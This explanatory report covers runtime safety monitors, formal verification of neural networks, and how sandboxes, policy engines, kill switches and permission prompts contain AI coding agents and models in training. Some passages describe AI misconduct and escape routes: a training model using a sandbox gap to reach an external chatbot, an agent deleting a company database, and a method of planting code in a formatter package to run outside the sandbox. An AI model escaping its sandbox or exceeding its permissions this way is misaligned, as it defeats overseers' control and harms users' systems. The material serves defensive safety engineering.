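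u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

A margin that obeys this rule can become very small but can't run out, just as repeatedly halving a number never produces zero. The cart can also always meet the limit, because the limit approaches −a (full braking) as h approaches zero and never falls below it.

For a cart moving at 2 metres per second, with a and k both equal to 1, the two methods compare as follows.

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Simplex | Barrier function: highest permitted acceleration |
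|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m | Network is free | 0.5 |
| 4 m | 2 m | Network is free | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 3 m | 1 m | Network is free | −0.5 (must brake at 0.5 or more) |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | Network is free | −0.75 |
| 2 m | 0 | Full braking | −1 (full braking) |

A small program, often called a safety filter, applies the limit. If the network outputs a command to brake at 0.8 when the cart is 3 metres away, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If the command is to accelerate at 0.3, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted value, which is braking at 0.5. For a robot arm with several joints, finding the nearest permitted command is a small optimisation problem, which the filter solves many times a second.

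The barrier function intervenes earlier than Simplex but more gently, and the network keeps some control throughout. A larger k delays the intervention. With k = 2, the cart could still hold its speed at 3 metres, and with a very large k the filter would behave almost like the Simplex switch.

Both methods must leave more room because of delay. Suppose reading the sensors, calculating and waiting for the brakes to respond takes 0.1 seconds in total. At constant speed, the cart would cover 0.2 metres in that time, but the monitor has to allow for the network accelerating it. At 1 metre per second squared, the cart would cover 0.205 metres during the delay and reach 2.1 metres per second, from which it needs 2.205 metres to stop. The total is 2.41 metres, which is 0.41 metres more than without the delay.

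Engineers can handle this by subtracting 0.41 metres from every distance, which is enough for any speed up to 2 metres per second. The margin at 3 metres from the wall is then 0.59 metres, and the barrier function requires braking at about 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the monitor checks the cart only at intervals, the interval also counts as delay, because the network may do something dangerous just after a check.

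### Shields for discrete choices

A barrier function suits commands that vary smoothly, such as acceleration. If a learned component chooses from a list of actions instead, engineers can use a shield, which computes the safe actions for each state in advance.

Suppose the network now decides once a second whether the cart speeds up by 1 metre per second, holds its speed or slows down by 1 metre per second. The cart travels at the new speed until the next decision. It may come to rest against the wall but must not run into it. The computation works backwards from a crash, first marking every state in which all three choices lead to one. Moving at 2 metres per second with no distance left is one such state, because the cart would hit the wall even after slowing to 1.

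Next, the computation marks each state in which every choice leads to a crash or to a state already marked. For example, it marks the state in which the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second. If the cart slows to 2 metres per second, it reaches the wall at that speed, a state the first step marked. Any other choice causes a crash at once. The computation repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark.

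While the cart is running, the shield blocks any choice that leads to a crash or a marked state. When the cart is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, the shield blocks speeding up, which would cause a crash within the second, and holding speed, which would make a later crash unavoidable, so the only choice left is to slow down. At 3 metres and the same speed, the shield would block speeding up and leave the other two choices to the network.

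A shield covers every listed state, so its guarantee is as strong as a mathematical proof, provided the list describes the real system. But the list grows very quickly as objects are added. With 100 distances and 20 speeds, the cart has 2,000 states. Adding a pedestrian with 100 possible positions and 5 walking speeds would raise this to 1 million, and the shield would have to allow for every move the pedestrian could make. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plants, which have 4 to 25 states, would therefore be easy to shield, but a city street would be hard.

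### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, which means monitoring an untrusted controller while it runs and overriding it before the aircraft leaves its safe envelope. The standards organisation ASTM International first published a standard practice for it, F3269, in 2017. F3269 is intended for aircraft functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

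In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014, the untrusted controller is the pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground. In 2016 it pulled an F-16 out of a dive over Arizona after a trainee pilot lost consciousness.

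Like the Simplex monitor on the cart, this system waits until the last safe moment to intervene. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. No simple formula gives the safety margin here, so the system simulates the fallback to check whether it would succeed. The stored map contains only terrain, so the system does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

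### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two machines to test Simplex with neural networks. Each used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network ran in one virtual machine on ordinary Linux, where software faults and cyberattacks are more likely. The monitor and fallback ran in another, which controlled the motors, so the network's commands had to pass through that virtual machine to reach them.

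The first machine was a rotary pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end. Its state consists of two angles and their rates of change. Nesti and colleagues used these four values to calculate an instability index, which was 0 when the pole was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which they expected the fallback to recover. The fallback was a standard linear controller, and the advanced controller was a small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index had dropped below 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers might have alternated rapidly.

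When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back near its balance point, and the network then resumed control.

The controller sent a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 round trips through the network took 3.98 milliseconds, leaving a margin of only 0.02. The monitor also checks whether the network has delivered a fresh output, so the fallback can take over if the output is late.

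Nesti and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the pendulum's guarantee. First, the monitor checked only the current state and did not predict the next one, so a single bad command could in principle have moved the pendulum from inside the region to a state from which it could not recover. They left out the prediction because computing resources were limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they never saw this happen. Second, the estimate could have been wrong. They checked states along the region's edge while varying the simulated pendulum's parameters by 5% and found none from which the fallback failed to recover, but they note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

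The second machine was a rover that had to drive down a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. A network set its speed and direction from three lidar distance measurements. The fallback divided the space around the rover into zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 metre per second when one was in the next. If an obstacle entered the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. To test the front zones, the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second and sent the rover towards a wall. The rover stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between lidar readings.

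A simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The zones repeatedly limited the rover's speed, and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

The side zones were sized less rigorously. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so the researchers shrank them to avoid constant false stops. They considered this safe because the network's output could not exceed 1 metre per second. But that limit was a property of the untrusted network itself, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover still completed that run, but one successful run is much weaker evidence of safety than a margin calculated for the rover's top speed.

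Both networks were tiny compared with the models in modern cars and robots. Their size matters less than in most AI experiments, because the monitor's calculations would be the same for a network a million times larger. But a larger network would respond more slowly and might make the monitor intervene more often. The monitor's perception task was also easy, since it needed only the distance to the nearest object, which lidar measures directly. The rover used its camera only to recognise a QR code at the end of the course.

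### Sandboxes and policy engines

A software agent's commands leave no time to intervene once they start to run. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with a single request, so a monitor could not have stopped the deletion partway through. Software engineers therefore mostly limit in advance what an agent can access.

Codex, for instance, relies on the operating system to enforce its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists mechanisms including Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. The operating system blocks any command that tries to write to a forbidden folder, whether the model issued it on its own or was tricked into doing so.

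OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how the company chose the default limits. Commands can read files outside the project because compilers and other tools need libraries from all over the machine. This may expose passwords and access keys, though without network access a command can't upload them directly. Even inside the project, the agent can't edit Codex's settings folder or the folder where the version control program Git keeps hooks, which are scripts it runs automatically.

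An agent can still cause harm inside these limits. In OpenAI's example, an agent adds malicious code to a copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in the project's folder of installed packages. Git often ignores that folder, so the change may not appear in its list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can do, but not what other programs later do with the files those commands leave behind. OpenAI has closed this route for Git hooks and relies partly on training to keep the model from using the others.

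When a limit needs finer distinctions than a sandbox makes, engineers can use a policy engine, a rule-based permission check that runs outside the model. Codex has one for network traffic, which users can turn on when they give commands network access. It permits only the listed addresses, and a rule that denies an address always overrides one that allows it. The engine checks only the destination, so the model's explanations cannot affect the decision. For the same reason, if a developer allows a file-sharing site, the engine will let the agent upload stolen data to it.

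Before the engine allows a connection to a named site, it looks up the site's IP address and blocks the connection if the address belongs to the user's private network. As with the cart, the state can change after the check, since an attacker who controls the site's domain name could switch the address before the engine connects. OpenAI describes the check as best-effort and recommends stricter controls at a lower level of the network where this kind of attack is a concern.

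### Stops that do not pass through the model

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a gap in its sandbox's network restrictions to contact an external chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the company's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually two and a half hours later.

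OpenAI had set out rules for such cases a month earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm, they were supposed to pause the activity. If the September alert had that priority, the stop came about two hours late. The monitor had worked well, but the connection between it and the mechanism for stopping the activity was weak.

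On November 9 OpenAI announced a new stopping mechanism. Its *Control Room* states that the mechanism halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how this works. Each research job receives an identification number when it starts, and sends this number with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with the Control Room system whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine refuses its requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent authorisations because there are so many requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

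NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out that the shutdown does not depend on the job responding to an instruction. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs, while all jobs reach a model through the same few routes. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request. A robot's emergency stop works the same way, since a broken wire in its circuit also cuts power to the motors.

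The 35-second limit covers only the time after the decision to stop. With September's timings, the run would have continued for up to 19 minutes even if the reviewer had ordered a stop immediately. Even 35 seconds would have been too long to save PocketOS's database, since that agent needed only about nine. Control Room blocks only model output, so staff might have to separately stop any program that the agent had already started. A sandbox is therefore still necessary to limit what can happen before a stop takes full effect.

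OpenAI combines the two. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company conducts frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It has also arranged its networks so that an agent that compromises one job or supporting service should not gain access to the internet. Repeated escape attempts are a good way to find weaknesses, but their failure does not prove that none remain, whereas the calculation for the cart covers every command its network could give.

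### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation for the cart depends on an accurate value for braking. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the cart at 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1, a cart that starts to brake 2 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second will hit it at about 0.9 metres per second. Engineers can prevent this by assuming the weakest braking they expect. The stopping distance then rises from 2 metres to 2.5, and with the 0.1-second delay the cart needs almost 3.

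This extra caution also slows the cart unnecessarily on dry floors. A network that drives very well is of little benefit if the monitor keeps overriding it. Engineers and their customers are then tempted to shrink the margins, as Nesti and colleagues did at the sides of their rover. Tesla's request for exemptions from fixed limits arose from a similar conflict.

The wall in the example is stationary. Suppose instead that two carts approach each other, each moving at 2 metres per second, and that each has a monitor that treats the other cart as a wall. Either monitor would stop its cart in time if the other cart were stationary. Both monitors brake fully once the gap has shrunk to 2 metres, but each cart needs 2 metres to stop and has only 1, so they collide, each at about 1.4 metres per second.

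Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, find this problem in telephone and data networks. One controller may increase the resources in use to carry more traffic while another shuts equipment down to save energy. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can make the service worse. A decision can also become wrong after a monitor approves it, because another controller changes the conditions the approval depended on. They conclude that existing methods do not provide a unified way to assure such combinations, and propose that a monitor record the assumptions behind each approval and check whether they still hold.

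Timing assumptions can also fail. The pendulum's slowest measured response was just inside its limit, but later responses could be slower because response times vary on ordinary operating systems and graphics processors. Simplex still works well if only the network is late. The margin has to be large enough to cover any delay in the monitor or the brakes, so engineers run these parts on software with predictable timing.

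The method also assumes that engineers can define the unsafe states and that the machine has a fallback that leads to safety. Some hazards and machines do not meet these conditions.

### Monitors that rely on learned perception

The rover's lidar measured distance without a neural network. Many machines need a network to detect what is in front of them, and a monitor that uses the network's output depends on its accuracy.

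Engineers can allow for short lapses by enlarging the margin, because a lapse has the same effect as a delay. If a camera network processes ten images a second and misses the wall in three in a row, the cart travels 0.6 metres without braking, or somewhat more if it is accelerating. But if the wall is made of glass, the network may never detect it, and may report the distance to whatever stands behind it. The monitor, though working correctly, will then subtract the stopping distance from a figure that is too large and let the cart continue, and no margin of reasonable size would prevent this.

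The monitor then guarantees only that the cart will not hit the wall if the perceived distance is accurate to within the allowance. This still rules out collisions caused by the driving network alone. Suppose the driving network makes a dangerous decision in 10 of every 1,000 approaches to a wall, and the perception network misses the wall in 1. Without a monitor, there could be 11 collisions. With a monitor, only the approach with the missed wall should end in a collision, provided the brakes and the monitor work. The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from testing the perception network, and calculations about braking cannot improve it.

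*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large models, and discusses how to make its inputs more dependable. Neural networks would turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, their positions and the uncertainty of each observation. A network should output "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high or when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. A cautious monitor could treat an unknown region as an obstacle. This would not help if the network missed a glass wall and reported low uncertainty.

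They also point to statistical methods for deriving error bounds, such as conformal prediction. Engineers compare a network's estimates with the true distances in a set of test cases and find the error that, say, 99% of cases do not exceed. If this is 0.3 metres, the monitor subtracts 0.3 metres from every estimate. This should be enough for about 99% of new measurements, as long as they come from conditions like those of the test. At ten measurements a second, the error would still exceed 0.3 metres about once every ten seconds. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the cart would be far from any wall or the next measurement would correct the error. But errors often persist from one image to the next, and the 99% figure does not measure how often they do.

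OpenAI's external stop also depends on learned components, which usually have to detect the problem first. According to its August description, small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and refer suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. Once Control Room receives a stop order, its response is fixed and the time limit applies, but it won't receive one if the classifiers and investigators miss what an agent is doing.

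## The case for proving properties of the neural network

Tests can show how often a perception network errs on a sample of inputs, but not that it will never err on others. Researchers in formal verification therefore try to prove properties of the network itself. After training, its parameters stay fixed, so the network is a mathematical function built from multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear steps. A claim about its output for every input in a given range is then a mathematical statement that may be provable. A proof would give the network a specification it is certain to meet, though only for the behaviour the claim covers.

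### Bounds and splits

One of the most common nonlinear steps is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and this output:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose y controls a valve and must never exceed 1.6. Interval arithmetic covers every value of x from 0 to 1 by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, whereas testing a thousand values would leave gaps between them. Over this range, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output is between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's output is also between 0 and 1, so y can't exceed 2.

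The bound from interval arithmetic is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.6. The true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic adds the largest values of both terms, even though the first is largest at x = 1 and the second at x = 0. Splitting the range at 0.5 and bounding each half separately gives a tighter bound.

| Range of x | First term | Second term | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
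| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two halves together prove that y never exceeds 1.5, which is enough. Splitting into quarters would lower the bound to 1.25.

A verifier can also get a better bound with linear bound propagation, which tracks how each term depends on x. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is never greater than x, and ReLU(1 − x) is exactly 1 − x. Their sum is therefore at most x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum, without any splitting. The bound is rarely exact in a real network, because the straight lines that replace the ReLUs fit less well and the errors build up from layer to layer.

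Practical verifiers therefore divide the problem when such a bound is too loose, and bound each part separately. They may split the range of an input, as above, or split on a ReLU, treating positive and negative values as separate cases. They also search for a counterexample, since a single input that breaks the property disproves it.

The work can grow exponentially because every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Ten such ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Splitting input ranges has the same problem. Halving every range gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 values. Verification is practical only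 because many ReLUs have inputs that keep the same sign throughout the range being checked, or do after a few splits.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

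Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. While searching for a solution, it temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to violate the ReLU function. If repeated attempts to correct them fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs needed splitting.

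| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
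| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Violated |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each | Proved |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the property wrongly ruled this out. The violation after a weak left turn was a real error, which simulations had also found. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

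### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports eleven in July 2026. Three verifiers now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. Its results on a selection of the problems show that progress has been uneven.

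| Network | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, but the winner solved all of the VGG16 problems. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the organisers had removed the easy cases from the transformer test. Even so, these transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, have only two or three layers and correctly classify only about 60% of ordinary images.

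Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result warrants some caution because ACT received ten penalties on other problems for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The competition can detect a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, and the transformer set excludes most cases where one is easy to find. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of problems built around hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with Claude Code in two months, received no penalties. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that others can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

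Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that runs in the product. Verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network's output can vary with the precision and order of its additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour. The exact version was harmless and passed verification, but the deployed version could misclassify most inputs. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attack requires someone who can tamper with the network and knows where it will run, but a proof should still cover the hardware and software as well as the parameters.

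### From one output to the whole loop

Reluplex proved that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. This does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how quickly they turn and what the networks advise over the following seconds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks' advice and the aircraft's motion together over time. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

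They started from every near-collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time, much as a shield is computed backwards from a crash. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. If they could trace a near-collision back to a normal starting position, they replayed the encounter without rounding.

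Searches found failures in the original networks, usually within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. For the proof to apply, a real aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way. They found another near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

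Simulation alone could easily have missed some of these failures. The system's developers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters between aircraft that were changing relative altitude, they found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs of the whole loop for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran's method works for a network of any size because it only has to run the network, but the number of cases grows too quickly when there are many inputs.

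### Properties that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify because the original table gives the right answer for each situation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares networks with the table and finds that they consistently perform worse where an alert is needed than where the aircraft is clear of conflict. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a remedy that keeps the network but stores the table's answer wherever the two disagree. Engineers can then check the combined system against every entry in the table.

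No such table exists for camera images, which is the main objection to relying on proofs. An engineer would like to prove that a car brakes for every image that contains a pedestrian, but nobody can define that set of images in terms of pixels. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a safety property requiring that the network always predict a right turn if the image "indicates" one. The difficulty is in defining "indicates", because engineers who could do so precisely might not need a network to recognise such images.

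One reply is to prove local robustness, which requires no definition of a pedestrian. The engineer takes a photograph with a known label and proves that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount δ. For that photograph, the proof would rule out errors like AlexNet's ostrich caused by changes within δ. It doesn't cover photographs that nobody has tested. If the network already misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof shows only that it will also miss the pedestrian in very similar ones.

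The changes are also small. In the transformer problems, δ is 1/255 of the brightness range. In another set of competition problems, an indoor robot's camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres, which a robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers in 10 microseconds.

Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this tends to make the networks less accurate on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues list one network that correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the set, a verifier also proved that changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value would not alter the answer. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified 57.2% of the set correctly, and its answers were also proved robust for 35.5% of the set.

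Language is harder still, because words do not change by small amounts. The competition's sentence classifiers avoid this problem by using a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. One classifier recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The researchers reworded each sentence without changing its meaning and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box, which it did in 418 of 1,080 cases. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a rewording that nobody tried may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any real sentence.

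Another reply is to leave perception out of the proof and verify only a small learned controller behind it. The controller receives a few quantities, such as position and speed, so engineers can state what it must do. The drone controller in the table is an example. Its designers trained it together with a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If the function's value falls at every step, the drone settles where it should. In another set of problems, a single network represents a controller, the machine's movements and a safety condition, and the verifier checks whether every state counted as safe leads to another safe state. Three verifiers solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

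These proofs cover the whole loop, but they are only as reliable as the model of the machine. The model of the drone's movements, for instance, was a second neural network trained to approximate them. Like the cart's monitor, the proofs also depend on perception to supply the correct position and speed.

Some researchers try to include the camera by modelling it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) and similar work connect the machine's state to the images that the controller receives, so that a verifier can work with positions instead of arbitrary pixels. The 2025 paper tests the approach on braking in a driving simulator and on three simple control tasks. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds lighting and weather, and aims to prove safety for every condition in a stated set. Engineers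 can then write the property in terms of distances and speeds, but they must show separately that the model covers the images a real camera will produce, because the proof does not cover effects, such as glare, that the model never produces.

Zheng and colleagues consider both scale and specification severe obstacles to proving properties of large models. They would reserve proofs for components and interfaces whose correct behaviour engineers can state, and rely on runtime assurance for the rest.

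## The case for judging learned components by their record

Most learned components in service are too large for anyone to prove much that is useful about them, and some of their decisions, such as whether a user has consented to a command, have no formal specification. Companies that run them at scale can still count how often they fail. Supporters of judging components by this record argue that it should be compared with the record of whatever the component replaces, often an inattentive person, to see which fails less often.

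Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an organisation of US state road safety offices, thinks driverless cars should be judged by their record. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected these cars to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers. He also argued, in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, that data from millions of miles should count for more than a single viral video.

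Waiting for a flawless machine also lets preventable harm continue. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that compared deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, deploying earlier prevented more harm.

### How closely people read permission prompts

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%. Independent studies give more direct evidence of approval fatigue because they examine how carefully people check agents.

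Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets, without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% against 43%). The survey relies on self-reports, and its participants, recruited mostly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, are not a representative sample.

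*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead used records of behaviour, comparing each reviewer's early and late reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The shift remained after controlling for calendar time, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that the agents had improved. People usually give code review more attention than a permission prompt, so fatigue may well be worse at the prompt.

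Frequent prompts also lead people to weaken the other protections. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users of OpenAI's Codex switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox. Others write broad rules, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let Codex run any command that begins with "python" outside the sandbox. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions. People who keep the prompts may still approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

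The prompts contribute to weak user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompting. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

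### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for making auto mode the default is a controlled comparison between human testers and auto mode's classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its requests as usual. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

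The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers also became less careful as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

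The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the study tested only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode is unlikely to have blocked commands indiscriminately, since it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests, though those tests used a different version and different commands.

A more serious limit is that the testers were not working on their own code. If they approved a command that deleted a database, they lost nothing. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked an AI's work more or less closely depending on what was at stake, how much time they had and how interested they were in the task. A developer whose own database is at risk might block far more than 13.6%.

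One reply is that the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Another is that in Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. If higher stakes made people much more careful when approving actions, the survey should have shown the opposite. Developers might still have done better on their own projects, but they would have had to do more than six times better to match the classifier.

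The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier too, because a clearly dangerous command can be recognised from its text, without any knowledge of the project. The classifier lacks this advantage in cases like those of Ji and colleagues, where an action is dangerous only because the job or branch belongs to somebody else. A developer who knows which jobs are theirs might notice the mistake at once. The tester study therefore provides little evidence of how people and auto mode would compare on such actions.

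### A better human check

Ordinary prompts may also be a weak baseline. HSE assumes that a plant operator in a well-designed system fails on 1 demand in 10, which is close to the classifier's 11% miss rate, but the testers missed 86%. They may have missed more partly because a Claude Code user may get hundreds of prompts, nearly all harmless, while an operator in a well-designed plant gets few alarms, most of them meaningful.

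*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A check that consults a person five times a day may catch a malicious action that the same person would miss if consulted five hundred times. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment on people. Anthropic's data suggest that fatigue within a session is only part of the problem, since even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

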